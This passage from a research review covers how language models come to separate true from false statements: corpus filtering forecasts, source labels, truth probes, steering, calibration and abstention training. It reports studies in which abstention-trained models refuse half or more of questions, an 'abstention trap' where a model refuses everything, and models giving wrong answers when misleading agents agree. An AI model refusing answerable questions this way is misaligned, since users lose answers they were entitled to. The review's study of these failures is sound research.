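In the three sciences, 6–8% of the pages that took a side contradicted the right answer. A model that copied those frequencies would be wrong far more often than one time in a thousand. The share of false pages is probably higher for rumours and recent events, which exam questions tend to avoid.

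The larger the pool of text, the more training a model needs before unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through a pool of 670 million tokens, three through a pool of 2 billion and ten through a pool of 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated from these results to a pool of 240 trillion tokens, roughly all of Common Crawl before 2023. They assumed a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters in one estimate and four passes through the text in another. In both estimates, unfiltered text overtakes filtered text at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations.

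The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 1/2,000 of 10³⁰. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. If that growth continued from mid-2025, a run would reach 10³⁰ operations after about 4.7 years, in early 2030. Mohri and colleagues cite a slower forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030, which would put 10³⁰ in about 2031.

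The growth of training runs may also slow. Epoch AI attributes about a third of past growth to longer training runs, and expects these to reach their most economical length, about nine months, by around 2027. The leading companies have also been expanding faster than the world's total supply of AI computing, which they can't do indefinitely. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. If training runs grew only that fast, they would reach 10³⁰ operations in 8.3 years, in late 2033.

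These dates are extrapolated from experiments whose largest pool was 1/24,000 the size of the final one. Other studies disagree about the trend. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that the best share of text to keep grew with computation, but at different rates for two web pools. Extending the two fitted curves suggests that developers should keep all the text at about 10²⁵ operations for one pool and about 10³⁰ for the other, which had already gone through RefinedWeb's filters. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found no clear relation between computation and the best filtering threshold.

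A crossing point in the early 2030s would be the date when filtering stops lowering the loss, not the date when models can separate truth from falsehood. A developer who then stopped filtering would train the model on more falsehoods, which it would have to distinguish from the truth by itself.

### Learning which source to rely on

A source label keeps a document in the corpus but gives the model information about where it came from. For the label to help with new claims, the model has to learn how accurate the source's earlier claims were. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tested whether ordinary training has this effect.

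They fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, using facts about 4,000 famous people and six questions about each. In most of the questions, a random string replaced the person's name. For example, "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. Separate documents, called definitions, paired the strings with names. Each definition began with a tag, a random string of six characters. The two main tags are called A and B here.

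In the first stage of training, definitions with tag A agreed with the questions and answers. For example, if xyz was defined as Cleopatra, the answer to a question about what xyz did was "queen". Definitions with tag B were wrong, so if abc was defined as Socrates, the answers about abc did not fit Socrates. Definitions and questions were in separate documents, so the model could learn that tag A was reliable only by connecting them.

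The second stage contained only definitions, of new strings and new people. Some had tag A and some had tag B, but this time all were correct. Afterwards, the model answered more questions correctly about people whose definitions had tag A than about those whose definitions had tag B. The training loss was nearly the same for both kinds of definition, so the model had learned to predict both about equally well but made less use of those with tag B when it answered questions.

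The effect held across 20 runs with different random tags. The tags were random strings with no meaning from pretraining, and nothing in the second stage showed which was more reliable. The difference must therefore have come from the first stage, which changed how much the model learned from later text. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning because the model learned how to learn without training designed to teach it that. In this limited sense, it met the third partial goal of learning which sources to rely on.

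The effect was small. It became noticeable in the Pythia family at about 1 billion parameters, and the researchers expect it to grow with larger models and datasets. They also found a weak version in a tiny model trained from scratch on number puzzles. The effect appeared on direct questions such as "What is the name of xyz?" only if the definitions put the person's name last.

One result doesn't fit the explanation. The second stage also included definitions with a tag the model had never seen. On direct questions, the model did better with this tag than with the reliable one, although a source without a record should presumably rank between a reliable one and an unreliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this. When they combined the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag.

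The researchers also varied how often each tag was right. When tags A and B were each right half the time, the model treated them alike. When A was right 95% of the time and B only 5%, the model absorbed A's errors more than B's true statements, even though the questions and answers in its training text contradicted A's errors and supported B's true statements. A source's usual accuracy can therefore make a model more likely to absorb its mistakes.

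Reliability in this experiment meant agreement with other training text. On the web, a source that repeats a popular misconception also agrees with a lot of other text, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories could gain influence this way. Their datasets were small and artificial, and Slocum and colleagues saw no such effect when more realistic documents cited famous institutions.

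### Web addresses as labels

An earlier study, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), gave developers a reason to try labels on a whole corpus. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on invented biographies and measured how much knowledge they stored. When each fact appeared 100 times, a model stored about one bit per parameter. Adding seven tokens of junk for every useful token reduced this by a factor of 20. Putting a special token before each useful passage limited the reduction to a factor of two, although nothing told the model what the token meant.

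Repetition also helped. When each useful fact appeared 1,000 times, junk reduced capacity by a factor of only 1.3. But the junk did not contradict the useful text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that Allen-Zhu and Li defined usefulness by how often documents about a subject appeared, not by whether those documents agreed with other text.

Real web pages already come with a source label, their address. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the site's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training, but did not train the model to predict the name. They removed it for the last 10% so that the model would also work without one. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens had the same average score on ten benchmarks as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion.

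The method worked equally well when Gao and colleagues replaced each site's name with a random string, so the model didn't need a name that identified the site as an encyclopaedia or a gossip page. Labels that described a document's topic worked almost as well, which suggests that the benefit comes mainly from grouping similar documents rather than from the reputation of their sources. Reputation could still play a role, because the experiment with random strings shows that a model can learn how reliable a source is even if its name is meaningless.

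In the first study by Fan and colleagues, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. After 100 billion tokens, the addresses raised the average benchmark score only from 46.7% to 47.8%, so the saving in tokens looks larger than the underlying gain. The improvement appeared only when each prompt included five solved examples; without them, the scores were 46.7% and 46.9%. Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' version, possibly because they used different data and a different testing program.

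They also tried labelling documents with FineWeb-Edu's quality scores and found no benefit. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a second study by members of the same group, revised this conclusion. It noted that the scores had been rounded to whole numbers, which left only three levels. When the researchers kept one more digit, quality scores saved as much training as web addresses did. Detailed topic labels also helped, but broad ones did not. Combining addresses with detailed quality scores sped up early training but brought no lasting gain.

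A further experiment suggests that a model can estimate quality without a label. The researchers put the same five meaningless tokens before most documents, and the average score rose from 46.7% to 47.1%. In the model's last layer, attention from a document's words to these tokens differed between high-quality and low-quality documents. But quality again meant educational value, so this is not evidence that the model estimated accuracy.

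### Marking or masking unwanted text

Developers can also label text directly as good or bad. In conditional training, they put a quality marker before each document and later begin prompts with the marker for good text. Gao and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Tomasz Korbak and others labeled text with scores from a reward model, a program that predicts which text people will prefer. Prompting the language model with a high score then produced text people were more likely to prefer.

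One advantage of this approach is that false text stays in the corpus, so the model can learn to recognise it. The marker shows the model which version to predict, as the travel site's style does in the bridge example. Such a corpus would also contain true versions for contrast, unlike the documents with notices of falsity in the planting experiments. But someone has to decide which documents are true, and prompts need to include the right marker.

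Even a marker with a plain meaning may have only a limited effect. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues used "is" and "is not" as tags, the model absorbed the "is" statements better, as measured by direct questions about names but not by questions about where a person lived.

Web addresses can serve as markers too. On a test of common sense, Gao and colleagues' model scored 54.7% without an address, 60.9% with a trivia site's address, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. An address can therefore change which learned behaviours a model uses. In Fan and colleagues' first study, marking prompts with the highest quality score had a weaker effect, raising the average of the model trained on rounded scores from 46.6% to 47.0%, barely above the ordinary model's average.

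Selective loss, which Wang and colleagues used on toxic language, leaves unwanted tokens in the text but stops the model from learning to predict them. In the bridge example, masking the three mentions of 1921 changes the loss to −10 ln *q*, which is lowest at *q* = 1, so the model learns to answer 1912 every time.

A model can still learn from masked tokens, because it reads them as context for later tokens. Rathi and Radford trained one model with medical tokens masked and another with them replaced by a placeholder, then fine-tuned each on medical text until it matched a model trained on unfiltered data. The model trained with masking needed only about a quarter as much medical text as the one trained with replacement. If false claims were masked, a model might similarly learn to recognise them, but it might also absorb them.

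Errors in the labels would weaken the effect. If the labels had the same 11% error rate as the medical classifier and the errors were random, on average 8.9 of the ten correct mentions and 0.33 of the three wrong ones would remain. The model would then give 1912 a probability of about 0.96. A systematic error would cause more trouble. If the labeller consistently marked 1921 as the year the bridge opened, it would mask the ten correct mentions and leave the three wrong ones.

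### Effects on truthfulness

Mohri and colleagues judged filters mainly by the loss, and neither study by Fan's group included a test of truthfulness among its nine benchmarks. Gao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence because they included TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. They used models with 1.6 billion parameters to compare adding web addresses to the training text with stricter filtering and with more training.

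| Training | TruthfulQA | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 160 billion tokens | 35.2 | 55.7 |
| With a further quality filter | 37.8 | 56.0 |
| With 80 billion more tokens | 37.8 | 56.7 |
| With web addresses | 38.5 | 56.7 |

All three changes raised the TruthfulQA score by about the same amount, so the gain from addresses may reflect more efficient learning in general rather than a preference for true statements. Chance may also explain part of the gain, since each score comes from a single training run and at most 1,000 questions and could easily vary by a point or two.

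The models were also very small by current standards. Gao and colleagues found that addresses improved the ten-benchmark average in models with up to 8 billion parameters, but they trained the largest on only 80 billion tokens. The runs in the table that used 160 billion tokens took roughly 1.5 × 10²¹ operations each. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 is more than 300,000 times higher, so even a real gain in truthfulness at the smaller scale might not carry over to the models most people use.

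## Whether models already represent which statements are true

A model can score low on TruthfulQA because it can't tell misconceptions from facts, or because it can but still repeats misconceptions that people often write. If the model can tell them apart, developers only have to change how it answers, which they can do in post-training. Otherwise, they need a better corpus or a different way of learning from it. Truth probes can help distinguish the two cases because they use the model's activations, not the answers that TruthfulQA scores.

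### How to build a truth probe

A researcher first collects statements that everyone agrees are true or false. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses templates to produce true and false sentences about cities ("The city of Denver is in Vietnam"), Spanish vocabulary and the sizes of numbers. The researcher then runs each sentence through the model and saves the activations at one layer and one token.

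To choose the token, Marks and Tegmark asked Llama 2 13B to label the statement that Chicago is in Canada. They then replaced its activations, one position and one layer at a time, with those from an otherwise identical prompt about Toronto. The activations that mattered were those for the city's name, those just before the answer, and those on the statement's last word and full stop, by which point the model has read the whole statement.

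The simplest probe compares averages. If μ₊ is the average activation vector of the true statements and μ₋ that of the false ones, then

θ = μ₊ − μ₋ and *p*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ·*x*)),

where *x* is the activation vector of a new statement after subtracting the overall average, and *p* is the probe's score for "true". Suppose activations had only two numbers, and true statements averaged (3, 1) and false ones (1, 1). Then θ is (2, 0). A new statement at (2.5, 4) becomes (0.5, 3) after subtracting the overall average of (2, 1), so θ·*x* = 1 and *p* = 0.73. The probe ignores the second number because it doesn't differ between true and false statements. Real activation vectors have thousands of numbers.

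Many researchers instead use logistic regression, which has the same form but chooses θ to minimise errors on the training statements. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four kinds of probe. Logistic regression and another linear method did best, ahead of a small neural network, and accuracy peaked in the middle layers.

The last step is to test the probe on statements it hasn't seen. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), for example, holds back 30% of each dataset for this. But sentences from one template have a lot in common besides being true or false, so a more demanding test uses statements about a different topic.

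### Transfer to new topics

Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Transfer was weaker in the 7-billion-parameter version. Statements about numbers and statements about Spanish words have little in common except that they can be true or false, so the transfer is good evidence that the larger models represent something general.

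*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested whether wording alone could explain such results. A classifier given only the words of the city statements and their negations scored 0.50, chance level, on negated Spanish translations. Marks and Tegmark's probes had scored 0.96 and 0.99 on the same task.

In the same check, probes trained on "larger than" statements classified only 7% of "smaller than" statements correctly in the 13-billion-parameter model, and 55% in the 70-billion one. A classifier based on wording got none right. It presumably learned that a sentence beginning with a big number is true, which is wrong when the comparison is reversed. The 13-billion model's probe apparently learned something similar. Marks and Tegmark therefore trained probes on both kinds of comparison together, which prevents this shortcut.

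How well probes detect truth also depends on the format of the statements. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) trained probes on plain sentences and applied them to the same kind of sentence inside a chat. In layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B, a true statement outscored a false one 92% of the time, but in layers 24 to 30 the probe did no better than chance. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on single facts worked better on statements joined by "and" than on those joined by "or". *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) goes further and concludes that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance.

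### Negation and the number of directions

Early truth probes often failed on sentences containing "not". *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports that Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained this in 2024 by showing that models represent truth in two dimensions. One direction separates true from false in the same way for all statements, and the other depends on whether the statement is negated.

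Call these directions *g* and *s*. Going from false to true moves the activations by *g* + *s* in plain statements and by *g* − *s* in negated ones. A probe trained on plain statements learns *g* + *s*. Applied to negated ones, it measures

(*g* + *s*)·(*g* − *s*) = |*g*|² − |*s*|²,

which is negative whenever *s* is longer than *g*. The probe then calls true statements false and false ones true. Training on both kinds cancels *s* and leaves *g*.

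Vicidomini found this reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. A direction fitted to plain statements had an AUC of 0.981 on new plain statements and 0.079 on negated ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance. The general direction had an AUC of 0.954 on the negated statements. The model therefore represented whether negated statements were true, and the failure came from how researchers had trained their probes.

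In the same study, from July 2026, Vicidomini tested how much a single direction can capture in fourteen models with up to about 3 billion parameters. He wrote pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and took the direction along which the pairs differ most. The table compares this direction with a full linear probe in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Statements | Single direction (AUC) | Full probe (AUC) |
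|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of well-known facts | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact, many of them obscure | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 |

Both methods did worse on obscure facts, such as the mother tongue of a minor historical figure. When Vicidomini asked the model to complete 200 CounterFact statements, it got only 32% right. Mixing two collections hurt the single direction far more than the full probe, probably because the model represents truth along somewhat different directions for different subjects.

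Vicidomini argues that the gap between the two methods narrows as a model knows more, at least within a family of models. The results for all fourteen models give this limited support. The gap was smaller in the more knowledgeable of two Llama models, and it mostly narrowed with knowledge among the Qwen models. But the original Gemma 2 model reproduced 36% of the facts and had a gap of 0.098, while its instruction-tuned version reproduced 34% and had a gap of 0.007. Across all fourteen, knowledge and the size of the gap are almost uncorrelated. There is better evidence that neither method can extract much from a model that hasn't learned the facts.

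A developer with labelled examples can use the full probe. The number of directions matters more to someone without labels, who has to guess which of the prominent directions in the activations represents truth.

### Searching for truth without labels

Probes trained on labelled statements can only learn from questions that people have already answered. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), started this line of work.

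The method turns each question into a contrast pair, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't just detect the last word. It then looks for a probe that gives the two versions probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ with the lowest average value of

*L* = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]².

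The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything, which would give a loss of 0.25 per pair. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues evaluated the probe using whichever assignment gave higher accuracy.

CCS answered an average of 71.2% of questions correctly across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In one of the models, UnifiedQA, a prompt that began with wrongly answered questions cut the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was an early sign that a model can imitate errors in its prompt and still represent the right answer.

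Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the CCS loss doesn't single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, let *h* be 1 if the property holds and 0 otherwise. A probe that outputs *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* has zero loss, because the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, so they also ran experiments.

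Researchers asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, whether film reviews were positive, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The accuracy of probes trained with contrast-consistent search (CCS) and two other unsupervised methods fell to 50%, because the probes mostly detected which word had been added. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, they predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, Alice answered sample questions correctly except those about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the answer Alice would have given about a company, although the prompt hadn't stated it.

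A probe trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments. The right answer was present in the activations, but CCS could not reliably distinguish it from other prominent features. Burns had suggested that only a few features would look like truth, so researchers could list them and identify the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict web text.

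Later methods have not solved the problem. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove prominent distracting features by grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced internal coherence maximization, which searches for a set of true and false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. On small standard datasets, fine-tuning on these labels worked as well as fine-tuning on correct ones. But the method did no better than chance when "good" poems were defined as those that mention the sun, since nothing in the model connects the sun with the quality of a poem. This extreme case shows that the method can only find distinctions already prominent in the model.

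Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested various unsupervised methods, as well as probes trained on easy labelled examples, on Llama 3.1 models under less convenient conditions. When a prompt said that a character agreed with one solution to a maths problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. For political claims from a fact-checking site, they wanted labels for factual correctness, but nearly all the methods produced labels that matched a claim's political leaning better than its accuracy.

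The methods failed differently on mixtures of maths solutions and political opinions, in that they were about equally confident on both. A good method would give confident scores to the maths and middling ones to opinions, such as whether a policy is fair. Combining several probes helped in some tests but not reliably.

The best result came from a probe trained only on labeled comparisons of numbers, which distinguished malicious computer commands from safe ones in Llama 3.1 70B with an AUC of 0.87. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the AUC was 0.67. Larger models again seem to have a more general representation of truth, and using a few simple labels may be a better way to find it than using none.

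### Truth or popularity

Even a probe that works on every topic may be detecting something other than truth. Marks and Tegmark ruled out one alternative, the probability of the text. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false but has a probable ending, because "France" often follows "Paris". Among negated statements about Spanish translations, the correlation between truth and probability was −0.89. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at identifying which of these statements were true, while probes trained on truth did well.

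But most people also know where Paris is, so a statement about its location can't show whether a model represents truth or common belief. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge this problem with simple, uncontroversial statements. The mechanism Ravfogel and colleagues described could produce a direction in the model's activations for either.

TruthfulQA is a better test because its false answers are widely believed. Farquhar and colleagues found that unsupervised probes on Chinchilla performed poorly with a plain prompt, but improved when the prompt told the model to take each question literally and avoid common myths. Vicidomini's single direction scored 0.656 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.795 on CounterFact. We would expect these results from a direction that partly tracks how widely a statement is believed, but a small model may also not know the answers. The full probe's score of 0.841 on the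 mixed collection is more encouraging, although a classifier trained with labels may have learned the wording style of TruthfulQA's correct answers.

Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether truth probes score a false claim higher if many people once sincerely believed it. They wrote false statements that people of an earlier time believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and matched them with false statements on the same topics that those people would have rejected. In Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B, the two kinds scored almost the same.

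They then had the models play Charles Darwin and fourteen other characters. After fine-tuning on Darwin's manner of speaking, Llama would assert the old beliefs, but the probe's scores for them rose by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. When a challenger replied that many experts disagreed, the fine-tuned models defended these beliefs 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements that the characters would also have accepted. The models could evidently state a character's beliefs without adopting them.

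This is the best evidence here against the simple account that probes track popularity, but ruling that account out would still require testing the hardest case, false statements that outnumber their corrections in the corpus. Modern texts mostly mention the aether as a mistake, so a probe that tracked the majority view of today's web would also classify it as false.

Other results suggest that probes detect what a model has absorbed, whether or not it is true. When Slocum and colleagues planted false facts, standard probes classified most of them as true. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and applied them to models' own answers. The scores predicted whether a model would later retract an answer better than would be expected if they measured truth, since a model can be wrong and have no internal sign of it. In the bridge example,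 a probe would probably classify 1912 as true because ten documents give that date, even if the bridge opened in 1921.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that researchers may train a probe to reproduce their own judgements, because they label statements by what is true in the world rather than by what the model has learned. Most probes also classify every statement as either true or false, even though a claim about a person who never appeared in the corpus should fall into a third category.

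### Steering answers along a truth direction

If a model uses a truth direction when it answers, shifting its activations along that direction should change its answers. Marks and Tegmark prompted Llama 2 with statements about Spanish words and measured the probability of the label "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". They added the truth direction, θ, to the activations of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones. They scaled the effect so that 0 means no change in the probability difference, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse for true statements.

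| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations, difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from cities thus largely controlled how the models labeled Spanish translations, so the models do use this information. Probes that classified equally well could have very different effects, and in the smaller model the difference of averages worked much better than logistic regression. A direction learned from likely and unlikely text, which contained no factual claims, also had a large effect (last row), so successful steering doesn't prove that a direction represents truth.

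These shifts made models accept false statements as readily as they made them reject true ones. To get better answers, a developer has to apply the shift while the model is writing. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) did this after training a probe on each attention head, one of the many small units that move information between tokens. Many heads carried no usable signal. According to a summary by Sturgeon and colleagues, shifting activations along the truthful directions made models more truthful. But Marks and Tegmark point out that this earlier work did not test its shifts on a different kind of data from that used to find the directions. The gain might be smaller on other questions.

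In all these experiments, as in the similar one by Ravfogel and colleagues, the model had already learned the answer. Steering can't supply a fact missing from the corpus or fix one that the model learned wrongly.

### What this means for the date

Models released in 2023 already represented the distinction between true and false for well-known, uncontroversial facts. For these facts, developers don't have to wait for a new ability, but they still have to make models use the existing one in every answer. One reason models don't always use it may be that they overwrite some of the information about a sentence's truth as they turn to predicting the next word. Vicidomini's measurements of Llama 3.2 1B suggest this. The AUC of the single direction peaked at 0.69 and fell to 0.55 three layers later. Switching off the feed-forward parts of those three layers, which process each token separately,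 raised it to 0.74.

Misleading prompts can also make a model give wrong answers to questions it otherwise answers correctly. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, picked 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When the prompt included misleading material, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong name, the model's accuracy fell to 33.8%. Accuracy fell less on facts for which the model could also answer related questions. In one test with misleading agents, it fell by 17.6 percentage points on the facts with the most consistent answers to related questions and by 28.8 points on the facts with the least consistent answers. These failures are in how a model uses information it already has, and developers can work on them with existing models.

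The outlook is worse for misconceptions that appear more often than their corrections. If the direction tracks the majority view, better methods of reading it will make a model repeat that view more consistently, and progress will have to come from the corpus, source labels or outside evidence. An experiment on an open model such as Olmo, whose corpus anyone can search, could settle much of this. Researchers would pick false claims that appear more often than the truth, check that other documents contain enough evidence to refute them, and see which version a probe trained on unrelated facts classifies as true. If the probe favored the true version more often in larger models, that would be a reason to expect reliable separation sooner.

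When people can't check a claim, they can't label it to train or test a probe. Canavan and colleagues warn that an unsupervised method could fail on such claims without anyone noticing. A developer could then wrongly believe that a model reliably separates true from false information.

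## Training models to answer from what they know and to weigh sources

Developers can change how a trained model answers without changing its training corpus. They can train it to say "I don't know" when it is unsure, or give it documents to read before it answers. Abstaining prevents false answers only if the model is less sure of falsehoods than of the facts it has learned. Documents can correct a mistake the model is confident about, but they can also be wrong.

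### Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy

A model is calibrated if a fraction *p* of the answers it gives with confidence *p* are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that is always 70% confident and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, although its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. Confidence can mean the probability the model assigns to its tokens, a percentage it states, or its hedges and refusals. A model can be well calibrated on one of these measures and badly calibrated on another.

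Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran over 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, which have had only pretraining, were well calibrated when they answered directly, and small ones did about as well as large ones.

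Their explanation, like that of Kalai and colleagues, is that a miscalibrated model could reduce its loss by adjusting its probabilities, so pretraining tends to remove the miscalibration. This works for the meaning of whole answers only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Base models that reasoned through mathematical problems before answering usually couldn't do this, and they were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the answers sampled.

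The loss measures how well the model predicts its training text, not whether that text is true, so good calibration on these tests also depends on the corpus being mostly right about the subjects tested. In the bridge example, a confidence of 0.77 that the date is 1912 is well calibrated if, across many such disagreements, the more common date is right 77% of the time. The same model would be badly overconfident on questions about popular misconceptions.

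Post-training often weakens calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a version of Mistral 7B trained only to imitate example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, but a version also trained on pairs of better and worse answers did not. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence on competition mathematics from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the model became more confident even when it was wrong. The chat format adds to the problem because, according to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), post-trained models are overconfident when they judge answers presented as their own.

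It is hard to tell whether the leading models are becoming better calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the published reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### A scoring rule that makes guessing costly

Kalai and colleagues blame much of the guessing on how developers score tests. In nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, "I don't know" earned no credit, just like a wrong answer, so a guess could only help. They propose stating a confidence target *t* in the instructions and giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability *q* of being right, its expected score for answering is

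*q* − (1 − *q*)*t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only if *q* is greater than *t*.

With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper gives 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.) If a model's confidence in an answer is 80%, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. If these confidence levels are accurate, more than 75% of the answers it gives will be right, because it answers only when its confidence is above 75%.

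A developer who wants no more than one wrong answer in a thousand could set a target of 0.999. The penalty for a wrong answer would then be 999 points, enough to cancel 999 right answers. The model would meet the target only if its confidence levels were accurate. It would also have to distinguish questions on which it is 99.9% sure from those on which it is only 99% sure, a much finer distinction than any of the training experiments described below attempted.

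### Reinforcement learning with a reward for abstaining

In GRPO, the usual training method, the model writes a group of answers to the same question and a program scores them. The update then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions score above average and become more likely. *TIAR* (2026) notes that these rewards set the threshold for answering at 50% confidence.

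Wei and colleagues trained two small chat models on one set of factual questions and tested them on four sets. The table gives the average results, as percentages of questions, when the models answered without retrieved documents.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Imitating right answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
| Reward for right answers only | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
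| Neutral reward for abstaining | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| Imitating right answers | 21.3 | 78.7 | 0.0 |
| Reward for right answers only | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| Neutral reward for abstaining | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

Abstention training cut wrong answers by more than half in both models, but one model refused about half of the questions and the other refused more than two thirds. When the Llama model did answer, it was right 60% of the time, up from 38%, and Qwen was right 59% of the time, up from 27%. Both averages are above the 50% threshold, but the threshold Llama learned did not transfer to harder questions. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, about two thirds of the answers Llama still gave were wrong.

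Developers can trade wrong answers for abstentions by changing the reward for abstaining. In a version of the experiment with retrieved documents, Llama abstained on 24.0% of questions and got 19.4% wrong. With a half-point penalty for abstaining, it abstained on 15.4% and got 26.9% wrong. With a half-point reward, it abstained on 33.7% and got 15.8% wrong.

This kind of training can also fail completely. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" that can develop early in training, when the model gets few questions right. Most of the groups from which it learns about abstaining then contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so it learns that abstaining is always better. Once it abstains on every question, all the answers in a group get the same score and learning stops. TIAR and *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adjust the reward for abstaining to how often the model gets a particular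 question right. In the basic form of both methods, answering and abstaining still have the same expected reward when the model is 50% confident.

A user with a medical question may want a stricter confidence target than someone playing a quiz. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) trains a single model to follow whatever target the prompt gives. An earlier attempt by another team failed because the model made about as many errors at every target. The paper traces this failure to a step in GRPO that divides the difference between each answer's score and the group's average by the group's standard deviation.

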